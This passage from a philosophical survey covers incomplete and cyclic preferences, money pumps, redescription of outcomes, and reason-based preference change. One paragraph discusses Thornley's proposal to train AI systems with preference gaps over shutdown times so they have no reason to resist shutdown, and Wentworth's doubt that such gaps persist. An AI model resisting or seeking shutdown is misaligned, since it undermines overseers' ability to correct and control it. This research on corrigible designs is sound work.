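The same steps work for any finite number of options. (For infinitely many, the proof needs a form of the axiom of choice.)

Suzumura's condition is stronger than acyclicity. The drinker with the thousand cups has no cycle of strict preferences, but her 999 indifferences and one strict preference form a cycle, so no complete and transitive ranking can keep all her comparisons.

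It is also weaker than transitivity, and Richard Bradley thinks it asks for the right amount. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), he argues that if rational preferences need not be complete, they need not be transitive either, because transitivity can force a comparison on someone who has no basis for it. In his example, a teacher knows her students' marks only as ranges:

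| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

A teacher counts one student as better than another in a subject only if their ranges don't overlap. She ranks Ann above Bob because Ann is better at maths and Bob isn't better at English. She ranks Bob and Carol equal because each beats the other in one subject, and she leaves Ann and Carol unranked because their ranges overlap in both. Transitivity would require her to put Ann above Carol. The same problem arises if she instead treats overlap in both subjects as equality and one win each as a gap, which one could argue is more natural. Ann and Carol would then be equal, and transitivity would require her to put Carol above Bob, even though Bob is better at English.

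Bradley pairs the condition with a rule of choice, **strong maximality**. The agent eliminates every option that is worse than another, then every option she holds equal to an eliminated one, and so on. When all three students are available, the teacher eliminates Bob and then Carol, which leaves Ann. When only Ann and Carol are available, she may choose either. Bradley proves that, for finite sets, this rule always leaves at least one option exactly when the preferences are Suzumura consistent.

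### From degrees of belief to preferences

Philosophers developed the idea of extendability for degrees of belief as well as for preferences. Someone may be surer of rain than of snow without having a number for either. Richard Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983), represented such a person by a set of probability functions that all fit her judgements. Mark Kaplan's *Decision Theory as Philosophy* (1996) requires that at least one function fit them. Someone with very few opinions can still fail this requirement. For example, no probabilities fit a person who is surer of rain than of snow and also surer that it won't rain than that it won't snow. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), James Joyce applied the requirement to preferences too, calling it coherent extendibility.

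Isaac Levi also used sets of probability and utility functions, but he didn't assume that an agent could or should fill the gaps in her preferences. In *Hard Choices* (1986), an agent with conflicting values may regard several utility functions as permissible, and may have to act before settling the conflict, or without ever settling it. Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017) combines these ideas and represents the agent by a set of pairs, each with one probability function and one desirability function.

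For preferences among a finite number of options, the representation is simple. The agent has a set of utility functions, and

A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in the set.

A gap then occurs where the functions disagree. Any transitive relation can be represented this way. The agent can fill each gap in either direction, as in step 2 above, so the completions agree only on the comparisons she already holds. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* proves a similar result for choices in a quantum setting, where the set is in general uncountable.

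The representation can't describe the coffee drinker after her repair, because any function that ranks one lump above two and two above three also ranks one above three, a preference she doesn't have. Real people may need a model without this limit. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports that the standard models drop either completeness or transitivity and keep the other, but its experimental data show people departing from both. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested a model that drops both.

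### A small improvement

Suppose a collector can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. She may be indifferent, or unable to compare them. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley uses this example to explain the standard test, which is to improve one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gains an eleventh. If the collector still has no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar, she has a gap in her preferences.

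Call the egg A, the egg with a dollar A+, and the album B. She prefers A+ to A and doesn't rank B against either. This is easy to extend, and there are five ways to do it:

| Completed ranking | Ordered pairs added |
|---|---|
| A+, A, B | 2 |
| A+, then A and B equal | 3 |
| A+, B, A | 2 |
| A+ and B equal, then A | 3 |
| B, A+, A | 2 |

If gaps are harmless, the smallest repair is to change nothing. If she must complete her preferences, three rankings are equally close to her current ones, and they disagree about whether she should want the album most or least. A set of utility functions can represent her incomplete preferences without including all five rankings. One function that ranks A+, A, B and one that ranks B, A+, A are enough, because they agree only that A+ is better than A.

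Reading the gaps as indifference makes her preferences inconsistent. If A+ ∼ B and B ∼ A, transitivity implies A+ ∼ A, but she prefers A+. The resulting cycle, A ≽ B ≽ A+ ≻ A, is inconsistent in Suzumura's sense because it contains a strict preference. The classic money pump doesn't apply, because not every preference in the cycle is strict. *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin 2012) notes this limit and discusses an extension by Gustafsson that replaces the options with lotteries.

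Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) show in *Small amendment arguments* that the test is one of three arguments of the same form, and work out the rationality conditions under which such arguments reveal a gap. They conclude that the arguments need not threaten rational choice, and arguably do so only if the underlying preferences are complete. This fits the collector's case, because if she has no gaps, her lack of preference can only be indifference, which she then has to repair.

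A record of choices often doesn't show whether a person finds two options incomparable. Economists who infer preferences from choices usually assume that preferences are complete, which leaves no room for incommensurable options, as *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values. The people who supply the data must usually pick one of two answers and can't reply that the two are incomparable, so a fully rational person can appear less than rational.

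### The money pump against gaps

Suppose the collector has the egg and the dollar. A dealer offers her the album for both, and tells her that he will then trade her the egg alone for the album. She has no preference about either swap, so she may accept both. She then has the egg without the dollar, when she could have kept both.

Gustafsson calls this the single-souring money pump, where a "souring" is a slight worsening of an option. He points out that someone who replaced all her indifferences with gaps and changed nothing else would be no easier to exploit. He therefore stipulates that a gap, unlike indifference, survives some souring of one option. He also assumes that if a gap survives a souring of one option, it survives a souring of the other, because whatever makes the comparison perplexing affects both options alike.

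The pump doesn't force the collector to lose. She can keep what she has, or take the album and stop there, without acting against any preference. This matters because Gustafsson's own principle rules out only preferences that force an agent, in some possible situation, to violate a requirement of rationality. He does construct a forcing version of the pump, but it relies on a principle of precaution. Roughly, an agent shouldn't enter a situation in which she might permissibly make herself worse off if she can gain nothing by entering it. A collector who knows she will turn down the second swap doesn't obviously need this precaution.

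Thornley gives her a policy that guarantees she will turn it down. She never takes anything she likes less than an option she has already passed up. The policy blocks every money pump for completeness. Thornley argues that it never makes her act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices.

Suppose the policy did make her act against one of her preferences. She has passed up A and must now choose between B and C. She prefers A to B, so the policy requires her to take C, although she prefers B to C. By transitivity, she also prefers A to C. Both later options were therefore worse than A, and she could have foreseen this, so she would never have passed up A.

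Someone with a preference cycle can't follow this policy without acting against a preference. The dean's job candidate prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Once she has swapped A for C, the policy requires her to refuse B, which she prefers to C.

The main question is whether the collector's past may affect what she should choose now. Gustafsson's arguments assume **decision-tree separability**, which means that the rational choice at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach. On that assumption, the collector with the album in her hand may swap it for the egg alone, whatever she gave up to get there. Thornley's policy rules out the swap because of what she gave up. The policy leaves the gap in her preferences as it was, rather than giving her a new preference for the album over the egg. If she had instead found the album in her attic and were then offered the egg, she could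 still choose either.

The collector loses nothing by remembering what they have turned down, so someone who doesn't already think that rational agents ignore such options has little reason to accept the assumption in this case. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley similarly argues that someone who can't compare a scuba holiday with a safari can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time. He also argues that preference and permission are less closely connected than people usually assume.

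Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity and for the other axioms of expected utility assume completeness. If the money pump against gaps fails, an agent with gaps also loses one argument for making her preferences transitive.

The coffee drinker's preferences aren't transitive, so Thornley's proof doesn't cover her. Suppose she has no view about whether three lumps are better than one, and chooses three. She then pays a cent to swap three lumps for two, and another cent to swap two for one. She ends up with the cup she could have had at the start, but is two cents poorer. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) shows that she can avoid this too. An agent who uses **dynamic strong maximality** applies Bradley's rule to whole plans, and breaks ties against any plan that is worse than one she could have chosen earlier. If the drinker knows about both swaps,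 the rule eliminates every plan except taking one lump at the start. Petersen proves that a Suzumura consistent agent who follows the rule never ends up with something worse than she could have had, even under uncertainty if she reasons backwards from the last choice. Bradley's original rule doesn't guarantee this when the agent reasons backwards.

### Whether agents complete their own preferences

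An agent who turns down every swap across a gap may miss gains that she could have had. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that such an agent has a reason to get rid of her gaps. In their example two friends share a pizza, and their utilities for the toppings are as follows:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
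| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

As a pair, John and David prefer one topping to another only if both do. They prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but have a gap between anchovy and each of the other toppings. Offers of other pizzas arrive at random, and either friend can veto a swap. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, so the pair can get stuck with mushroom.

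John and David can do better with a contract in which each agrees to waive his veto with some probability. They choose the probabilities so that they expect to get anchovy exactly as often as before. The contract then only replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, which both friends prefer.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that this works whenever an agent, like the collector, prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third. They also show that if an agent's preferences have neither this pattern nor cycles, her gaps behave like indifferences, so a single utility function represents her preferences. They conclude that agents with genuine gaps tend to commit themselves to more complete preferences.

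They present this as the core of an argument and list its weak points. The argument assumes that the friends are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract, and that they agree about which offers are likely to come. The most serious problem is the veto, because a collector who always refuses to swap across a gap would refuse to trade her egg for the album, and so could never trade the album for the egg with a dollar. A contract would help her, but so would a better rule of choice. Petersen replies that an agent who follows dynamic strong maximality can't predictably do better by her own preferences, so she has nothing to gain from a contract.

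In the discussion below *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that such an agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if her preferences were complete. Petersen answers that behaving this way once doesn't reveal a preference. If the collector picks the album from a set that also contains the egg and the egg with a dollar, she may pick the egg with a dollar next time. Unexpected offers can narrow her gaps in practice. If she has chosen the album over the egg with a dollar, she must refuse an unexpected offer of the egg alone. But Petersen proves that when preferences are transitive and the options fall into separate groups, comparable only within each group, at least one option from each group stays open. The collector has one group containing the egg and the egg with a dollar, and another containing only the album, so she can still choose either the album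 or the egg with a dollar.

These authors mainly have artificial agents in mind. Thornley argues against the claim that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility because any other system would pursue strategies that leave it worse off. He has also proposed training AI systems to have preference gaps between outcomes in which they are shut down at different times, so that they have no reason to resist or seek shutdown. Wentworth doubts that the gaps would last.

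Even if John and David have good reason to fill their gap, their values don't determine how to fill it. The contract depends on how often strangers happen to offer each topping, much as the economists' indices depended on what the café served.

### Gaps and the number of smallest repairs

Coherent extendability doesn't remove ties either. The coffee drinker's original cycle has the following smallest repairs under each standard:

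| Her preferences must be | Pairs changed | Smallest repairs |
|---|---|---|
| complete and transitive | 2 | 3 |
| transitive | 2 | 6 |
| coherently extendable | 1 | 3 |
| acyclic | 1 | 6 |

Under coherent extendability she can drop any one of her three preferences. She can't weaken one to indifference, though acyclicity would allow that. If she became indifferent between one and three lumps, that indifference would still form a circle with her other two preferences.

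A gap in an agent's preferences before a change can remove a tie between smallest repairs. Grüne-Yanoff describes two agents who prefer A to B and B to C, and who later come to prefer C to B and then B to A. Only the agent who had never ranked A against C was left with a single smallest repair.

Grüne-Yanoff notes that this works only if preferences must be acyclic but need not be transitive, because transitivity would give both agents a preference for A over C. A set of utility functions can't represent the difference between the two agents either, although this difference affects how many smallest repairs they have.

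The unique repair has a drawback for the agent with the gap, however. Her original preferences could be completed only to the ranking A, B, C, but after the two changes they can be completed only to C, B, A. If she ever forms a view about A and C, she must now prefer C to A or make another repair.

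## How the description of outcomes changes the smallest repair

An agent can sometimes get out of a cycle without changing any preference, by describing the options in more detail. John Broome introduced the standard example in *Weighing Goods* (1991), and Mamou examines it at length in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018). Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to going mountaineering. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home.

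Maurice replies that he has four options, not three. If he stays at home when he could have gone mountaineering, he looks like a coward. If he stays at home when he could have gone to Rome, he doesn't. He ranks the four like this:

1. home, when the alternative was Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, when the alternative was mountaineering

This ranking has no cycle, and it leads to the same choice from each pair as before.

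Mamou also retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest takes one of two pieces of fruit and the host gets the other. Offered a big apple and an orange, the guest takes the big apple. Offered an orange and a small apple, the guest takes the orange. Offered the two apples, the guest politely takes the small one. These choices form a cycle, which disappears once a big apple that leaves the host an orange counts as a different outcome from a big apple that leaves the host a small apple.

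*Cyclical Preferences and World Bayesianism* (2022) similarly distinguishes an agent's actual valuations from its "pairwise preferences", which are hypothetical choices between two options. A rational agent's pairwise preferences can form a cycle, but its valuations cannot. On this view, Maurice's choices can form a cycle while his preferences need no repair.

### Broome's objection

The same move works on every cycle. Suppose the coffee drinker splits each cup into two versions, according to which other cup she could have had. She now has six options, and her three preferences are as follows:

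- one lump (instead of two) over two lumps (instead of one)
- two lumps (instead of three) over three lumps (instead of two)
- three lumps (instead of one) over one lump (instead of three)

No option appears twice, so the preferences can't link up into a cycle. The smallest repair is therefore always to change nothing. Broome calls this the emptiness problem, because a requirement of consistency that every set of choices meets requires nothing. He suggests two ways to limit redescription:

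- **Principle of individuation**: two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.
- **Requirement of indifference**: an agent may list outcomes as finely as she likes, but she must be indifferent between two of them unless they differ in such a way.

Either one brings back the coffee drinker's cycle. A cup with one lump tastes the same and contains the same sugar whichever cup she turned down, so she must be indifferent between its two versions, and likewise for the other cups. Together with her three strict preferences, these indifferences form a cycle, so her preferences aren't Suzumura consistent.

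Mamou takes both principles to count against Maurice, but they do so only if it is not rational to mind looking like a coward. Broome himself leaves open whether Maurice is rational.

Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, uses this problem to argue against the Humean view of preferences. A Humean can't accept a requirement of indifference, because it forbids certain preferences however well they fit with the person's other preferences. But without some such limit, consistency doesn't constrain what Broome calls practical preferences, which are preferences between options a person could actually choose between. Maurice's preference between the two evenings at home is not practical, because he can never be offered both.

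Gustafsson meets the same difficulty with money pumps. The dean's job candidate could refuse the last swap because she dislikes paying for contract A when she could have kept it for free, although she would pay for it in other circumstances. The forum post *A confusion about preference orderings* lists among the money pump's assumptions that preferences are coarse enough that past trades don't affect whether the agent wants the next one. Gustafsson argues that without limits on such distinctions, any sequence of choices would be compatible with acyclic preferences. He treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them, and he argues that it requires indifference in the candidate's case.

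### Replies to Broome

The philosopher James Dreier thinks Broome's limits are too strict. In a 1996 article, he proposes asking Maurice whether he would prefer staying at home, when the alternative was Rome, to going mountaineering. Maurice can never face this choice, but if he has the preference, he cares about how staying at home relates to the alternatives, and his choices are rational. They are not rational if he hadn't noticed the cycle or didn't care about it.

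Mamou offers two counterexamples:

- **Mauricette** makes the same three choices as Maurice for another reason. She loves skiing and loves Rome even more, but she gets homesick in Rome if she knows that she could have stayed at home. Nothing suggests that she would prefer any evening at home to skiing, so she fails Dreier's test, although her choices seem reasonable.
- **Alanis** is like Mauricette, except that the relief of not being homesick in Rome makes an evening at home better than skiing. She passes the test, but Mamou thinks that she passes for the wrong reason, since the source of her cycle is the relation between Rome and home.

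Mauricette's case shows that the test examines only one of the options that might need splitting. Dreier could extend it by asking whether Mauricette would rather stay at home or be in Rome without ever having had the option of staying at home. A cycle of three options needs at most three such questions, though Mamou objects that the burden grows in more complex cases. Alanis is a weaker counterexample because Maurice's list of four options gives her a consistent ranking too. She prefers one version of staying at home to skiing, and skiing to the other version.

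Preferences like these can also affect behaviour. Suppose a friend is about to phone Maurice to invite him climbing. If refusing would spoil his evening at home, he has a reason not to pick up. Someone who drew the distinction only to avoid being called inconsistent would have no such reason. Redescribing the outcomes therefore commits Maurice to more than his original three choices.

Pettit (1991), in *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology*, argues that people are moved by the properties of outcomes rather than by the outcomes themselves. In Mamou's illustration, John wants to go to the cinema tonight, but going would disappoint his mother, so the same outcome attracts him under one description and not under the other. Pettit concludes that decision theory alone can't determine when two outcomes are the same and must rely on everyday psychology to do so. Mamou agrees that the theory is incomplete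 but finds the appeal to everyday psychology unsupported.

Mamou replies that decision theory always assumes that the description already includes everything relevant to the agent. Maurice's two lists can't both meet this assumption. He has a cycle if the list of three is complete, but not if the list of four is. We need a separate theory of representation to determine which list is right, so Broome's argument doesn't refute the Humean view of consistency. This may be enough to defend the Humean view, but it doesn't help someone who wants to repair a cycle, because nobody has yet worked out the theory needed to determine whether there is one.

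Even if Maurice's list of four is right, he may sometimes have to rank "staying at home" as a single option, without knowing whether a friend will invite him climbing. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the desirability of an option is the average of the desirabilities of its versions, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an untroubled evening at home is worth 4 to Maurice, Rome 3, mountaineering 2, and an evening of looking like a coward 1. If p is the probability that staying at home means refusing a climb, then staying at home is worth

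4(1 − p) + 1p = 4 − 3p

If p is between one third and two thirds, the ranking that follows from everything he cares about is Rome, home, mountaineering. This ranking reverses two of his original three comparisons, so it is not one of the smallest repairs of the cycle, which each reverse only one.

In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson extend Jeffrey's theory to prospects about what could have happened. They show that an agent whose preferences depend on such prospects can still maximise desirability. Their theory would allow Maurice's evening at home to be worse because he could have been on a mountain.

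### Splitting an option into ten

Redescribing the outcomes can also leave a cycle in place but change which repair is smallest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* explains that logicians assume a specified set of options for every preference relation, usually one whose options are mutually exclusive. Many different sets meet this condition.

Let A, B and C again be the cups with one, two and three lumps. The café now serves the cup with three lumps in ten colours, C₁ to C₁₀. The coffee drinker doesn't care about colour, so she prefers B to all ten, prefers all ten to A, and is indifferent among them. The cost of each repair, counted in reversed comparisons, follows in four steps:

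1. She has 21 strict preferences: A over B, B over each of the ten cups, and each of the ten cups over A.
2. These form ten cycles, one for each colour: A ≻ B ≻ C₁ ≻ A, A ≻ B ≻ C₂ ≻ A, and so on.
3. All ten cycles contain A over B, so reversing that one comparison breaks them all. The ranking is then B, the ten cups with three lumps, A.
4. If she keeps A over B, she has to break each cycle separately. No two cycles share any other comparison, so she must reverse at least ten.

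| Comparison reversed | New ranking | Cost with one C | Cost with ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | C, A, B | 1 | 10 |
| C over A | A, B, C | 1 | 10 |

She could also move some of the colours to the top and the rest to the bottom. That takes ten reversals too, and she would no longer be indifferent between the two groups.

Letting her leave some pairs of outcomes unranked doesn't restore the tie. Reversing her preference for A over B changes two ordered pairs, while any other transitive repair changes at least eleven. If she only has to avoid cycles, she can drop that preference, which changes one pair, while every repair that keeps it changes at least ten.

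If the café offers a versions of A, b of B and c of C, reversing the preference for A over B changes ab comparisons, reversing B over C changes bc, and reversing C over A changes ca. The smallest repair doesn't involve the option with the most versions, which ends up in the middle of the ranking. Offering one cup in two colours is enough to break the tie, so the café can determine which cup ranks first. Two colours for C put B on top, two for B put A on top, and two for A put C on top.

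A detail that divides every option into the same number of versions does not change which repair is smallest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* describes a principle of this kind, which the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright called amplification. Someone who prefers p to q must prefer p to q both when some unrelated r is true and when it is false. If r is "the radio is on", each of the coffee drinker's preferences becomes two, every repair requires twice as many changes, and the three repairs remain tied. The tie breaks only when a detail divides some options into more versions than others.

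### The same problem with beliefs and probabilities

Belief revision similarly depends on the choice of basic sentences. Suppose someone believes that it is warm and dry, then learns that it is not warm. A simple rule of minimal change is to change the truth values of as few basic sentences as possible. If the basic sentences are "it is warm" and "it is dry", only the first has to change, so the person still believes that it is dry.

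Suppose that "the weather is matched" replaces "it is dry", where "matched" means either warm and dry or cold and wet. The new pair can express everything that the old pair could, and the person starts out believing both sentences. The smallest change is again to give up only "it is warm". But the person still believes that the weather is matched, and so now believes that it is cold and wet. AGM's postulate that wording makes no difference doesn't prevent this, because it applies to equivalent sentences within one language, and the rule obeys it in each language.

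The logician Rohit Parikh proposed a further postulate in 1999, in his work on "splitting languages". If an agent's beliefs divide into parts that share no basic vocabulary, news about one part should leave the others unchanged. This prevents the news about temperature from changing unrelated beliefs, but it does not determine which vocabulary to use. In the weather case, it preserves the belief "dry" in the first language and "matched" in the second.

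Halpern and Koller study the problem for probabilities in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*. One of their examples uses maximum entropy, a method that spreads probability as evenly as the information allows. If a language has only the word "colourful" and nothing is known about an object, the method gives a probability of 1/2 that it is colourful. If the language instead has "red", "blue" and "green", and "colourful" means at least one of these, seven of the eight possible combinations are colourful, so the probability is 7/8.

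In another example, the given information is that half of all birds fly. If the basic terms are "bird" and "flies", there are four equally likely cases, so the probability that something is a bird is 1/2. If the terms are "bird" and "flying bird", there are only three equally likely cases, because a flying bird must be a bird, so the probability is 2/3.

Halpern and Koller prove that this problem extends beyond maximum entropy. If a method gives the same answer under every legitimate translation between descriptions, it can conclude almost nothing beyond what follows by logic when the information contains no probabilities. Suppose it gives "colourful" a probability α strictly between 0 and 1 when nothing is known. By translation, "red", "blue" and "green" must each have probability α as well. If no object has two of these colours, then the probability of "red, blue or green" is 3α. But that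 is another description of "colourful", so its probability must also be α, which is impossible because α is greater than 0.

Similarly, a repair rule that ignored how finely the café lists its cups would treat the ten colours as one cup, so the three-way tie of the plain cycle would remain however many colours there were. Splitting the cup produced a single smallest repair only because counting each colour separately meant using the café's list as information about the coffee drinker's values.

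Halpern and Koller think that a choice of language often carries information, but not always. Two agents with different sensors that haven't observed anything yet shouldn't reach different conclusions about the distance to a tree. Halpern and Koller suggest methods that are unaffected by a selected class of translations. The class might include translating "colourful" into "red, blue or green" but not "red" into "sparrow".

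### Choosing a description

**Merging duplicates** is the simplest way to apply this to preferences. The agent treats a group of options as one if they all compare the same way with every option outside the group. The ten colours then count as one cup, and the tie returns. But the rule is fragile. If the café adds a tea that the coffee drinker prefers to a red cup with three lumps but not to a blue one, the colours no longer form a single group, and some repairs count as much larger changes.

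The rule can also merge options that the agent has good reason to keep apart. Suppose the lunch regular prefers each of ten curries to the soup. Reversing all ten preferences means giving up one judgement if he thinks that any curry is better than soup, but ten if he has tried each curry and formed a separate opinion of it. His preferences are the same in both cases, so his preferences alone don't determine whether he should merge the curries.

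Weighting is more flexible. Suppose each colour has a tenth of the weight of an ordinary cup, and a comparison counts according to the weights of the two options in it. Reversing the preference for B over all ten colours then counts as 10 × 1/10 = 1, the same as reversing the preference for A over B. An extra cup of tea makes little difference to the calculation. However, weights violate Kemeny's neutrality condition, which requires all the listed options to be treated alike, and they need a source. If they are based on how often the café serves each cup, the repair again depends on the café.

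Weighting preferences by strength doesn't solve the problem. The coffee drinker priced her preference for A over B at 8 and her preference for B over C at 12. If the cup with one lump now comes in two colours, A over B has to be reversed for each colour, for a total of 16, so reversing B over C becomes the smallest repair.

A procedure that ranks comparisons by firmness, as Haret and Wallner's does, avoids this. If her preference for A over B is the one she holds least firmly, she gives it up for every colour, whether there are two or a hundred. But the procedure works only for agents who have such a ranking.

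**Privileged properties** would fix in advance which properties are used to describe outcomes. The café might describe cups only by their sugar, but the choice of properties is harder in other cases. The encyclopedia's *Preferences* notes that someone's preference between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks may depend on whether she wants warmth, a shelter or a sculpture. Economists have tried to handle this by modelling how households turn goods into what they want, but such models are hard to determine. Without one, it is unclear whether the wood counts as one option or as three, one for each use.

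The agent's own concerns are a more natural source for the list of outcomes, and both Mamou and Dreier use them. The coffee drinker doesn't care about the colour of the cup, so she has three options and a tie. Maurice has four options and no cycle, because he cares whether he looks like a coward. On this approach the agent's values determine what counts as a change, whereas Broome and Gustafsson would add a standard of what it is rational to care about.

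But an agent's concerns can change too, so the quality of a repair based on them depends on how they arose. If Maurice minded looking like a coward before anyone pointed out his cycle, he has nothing to repair. If he starts to mind because it lets him keep all three choices, he is like Millgram's car salesman. No comparisons change in either case, but in the second he has acquired a new concern that may affect many of his other choices.

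## Preferences derived from ranked reasons

Most models of preference change start from an agent's comparisons and leave out her reasons for them. In *The Logic of Preference* (1963), von Wright called a preference **extrinsic** if the agent holds it because one option is better in some respect, as when her doctor tells her that claret is better for her stomach than hock, and **intrinsic** if she simply likes one option more. He too left out reasons, studying only intrinsic preferences, and only as held on a single occasion. Liu's *Changing for the Better* (2008) studies both topics he left out, the reasons for preferences and how preferences change.

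### Priority bases

Liu's model, part of which she published with Dick de Jongh as *Preference, Priorities and Belief* (2009), has two levels. The first is a **priority base**, a list of properties in order of importance, and the second is the ranking of options that follows from it. Her example is a house buyer who cares about cost, quality and neighbourhood, in that order. A house either meets a criterion or doesn't, so every house within her budget meets the cost criterion equally well. To compare two houses, she goes down the list until she reaches a criterion that only one of them meets, and prefers that house. If there is no such criterion, she is indifferent.

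Three criteria allow eight kinds of house, which she ranks as follows:

| Place | Criteria the house meets |
|---|---|
| 1 | cost, quality, neighbourhood |
| 2 | cost, quality |
| 3 | cost, neighbourhood |
| 4 | cost |
| 5 | quality, neighbourhood |
| 6 | quality |
| 7 | neighbourhood |
| 8 | none |

The eight kinds form 28 pairs, and she has a strict preference in every pair. A more important criterion outweighs any number of less important ones, so she prefers an affordable house with no other merit to an over-budget house that is well built and in a good neighbourhood.

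Liu took this rule from Optimality Theory, a linguistic theory in which ranked constraints determine which form of a word or sentence speakers use. Other rules give the buyer different preferences from the same three criteria. If she stops at the first criterion that both houses fail, all the houses over her budget tie. If she doesn't rank the criteria, and prefers one house to another only when it meets every criterion the other meets and at least one more, she keeps 19 of her 28 preferences and has no preference between the houses in the other nine pairs.

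Rankings that follow from Liu's rule are always complete and transitive, so a priority base cannot produce a cycle like the coffee drinker's. Preferring whichever option does better on most criteria, by contrast, can produce one. Liu also proves the converse, that every complete and transitive ranking follows from some priority base. For a finite set of options, this can be proved by defining a property that only the best option has, another that only the second-best has, and so on, and listing these properties in order.

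The proof is easy because anything can count as a reason, including "being the house at number 12". Broome's emptiness problem arises in the same way, since any cycle disappears if every difference between outcomes counts. The rankings the buyer can reach therefore depend heavily on which criteria she may use. With only cost, quality and neighbourhood, each counting in a house's favour, she can reach six of the 40,320 strict rankings of the eight kinds of house, one for each order of the criteria. She can reach all 40,320 if she may also combine the criteria with "and", "or" and "not".

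### Properties that become salient

*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2013) also explains preferences by reasons, but in its model the agent's priorities never change. Preferences depend on which properties of the options are "motivationally salient", meaning roughly that they currently move the agent. Preferences can change when a new property becomes salient or an old one stops being salient.

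The model has two parts. One is the set M of properties that are salient at the moment. The other is a **weighing relation**, a ranking of combinations of properties, which they also use in *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013). The weighing relation stays the same when M changes. The agent's preferences then follow from this rule:

A ≽ B exactly when the salient properties of A weigh at least as much as the salient properties of B.

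The house buyer's weighing relation could rank combinations of criteria exactly as the table does. Suppose she wins the lottery and cost stops being salient. An affordable house with no other merit then has no salient properties, so she prefers the well-built house in the good neighbourhood. Of her 28 preferences, 6 reverse and 4 turn into indifference, because houses that differ only in cost now tie. As in the sushi case, her preferences change but the weighing relation does not. The person with the sushi learned something about the fish, whereas *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (2009) deals with changes caused by experience or a psychological shift rather than by new information.

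If the buyer loses her fortune and cost becomes salient again, she regains all her old preferences. This resembles the AGM postulate of recovery, but it avoids Grüne-Yanoff's objection that a new reason may lead someone to regain a preference. In Dietrich and List's model, a new reason is a different salient property, so she regains the old preferences only if the old reasons return.

The model explains less if the buyer changes her mind while the same three properties remain salient. Her weighing relation is fixed and puts cost alone above quality and neighbourhood together, so some further property must have become salient. Her earlier preferences may not show how she weighs combinations that include this property, so someone who is free to name it can account for many changes after the fact.

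The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz compares the model with multi-attribute utility theory, a standard tool of decision analysis that represents each option as a list of attributes and assigns a value to each list.

### Suggestions and radical upgrades

Johan van Benthem and Liu proposed a logic in 2007 in which events change an agent's ranking directly. In their example, someone is indifferent between taking a trip and staying at home until a friend says "Let's take a trip!" This event, which they call a **suggestion**, removes every comparison that ranks an option without the suggested property at least as high as one with it. The person still ranks the trip at least as high as staying at home, but no longer ranks staying at home at least as high as the trip, and so prefers the trip.

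A suggestion never adds a comparison. If the person had preferred to stay at home, the suggestion would leave the two options uncompared. If they had already been uncompared, the suggestion would change nothing.

A **radical upgrade** is stronger. It puts every option with the property above every option without it, and leaves the order within each group alone. For a property p, the two operations are:

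- **Suggestion**: A ≽ B holds afterwards if it held before, unless A lacks p and B has it.
- **Radical upgrade**: A ≽ B holds afterwards if A has p and B lacks it, or if A and B are alike in respect of p and A ≽ B held before.

Both operations preserve transitivity. For the suggestion, suppose that A ≽ B and B ≽ C survive but A ≽ C does not. Then A lacks p and C has it. If B has p, the suggestion would have deleted A ≽ B. If B lacks p, it would have deleted B ≽ C. Both cases contradict the assumption that A ≽ B and B ≽ C survive. Completeness survives a radical upgrade, but a suggestion can destroy it. Someone who takes "Let's take a trip!" and then "Let's stay at home!" as suggestions ends up with no view on the two options, whereas two radical upgrades would leave them preferring to stay at home.

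In the terms of belief revision, a suggestion resembles contraction and a radical upgrade resembles revision. Suppose a friend tells the house buyer to go for quality. The buyer ranks the third and fourth kinds of house, which are badly built, above the fifth and sixth, which are well built. A suggestion deletes these four comparisons, and a radical upgrade reverses them.

Van Benthem and Liu can define both operations in propositional dynamic logic, which was developed for reasoning about programs. A definable operation builds the new relation from the old relation, tests of whether an option has a property, and a universal relation that links every option to every other. It may combine these in sequence or as alternatives. The logic can therefore translate any statement about the agent's preferences after the change into one about the situation before it.

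### Changing the reasons

In a two-level model, the agent can change her list of reasons and work out the new ranking from it. Liu shows that some changes to the list have exactly the same effect as an operation on the ranking:

- **A new criterion at the top** has the effect of a radical upgrade with that criterion.
- **A new criterion beside the list**, not ranked against the old ones, has the effect of a suggestion. The agent then holds one option at least as good as another only if the old list and the new criterion both support it.
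- **A new criterion at the bottom** only breaks ties. The agent keeps all her strict preferences and may acquire new ones between options that were equally good.

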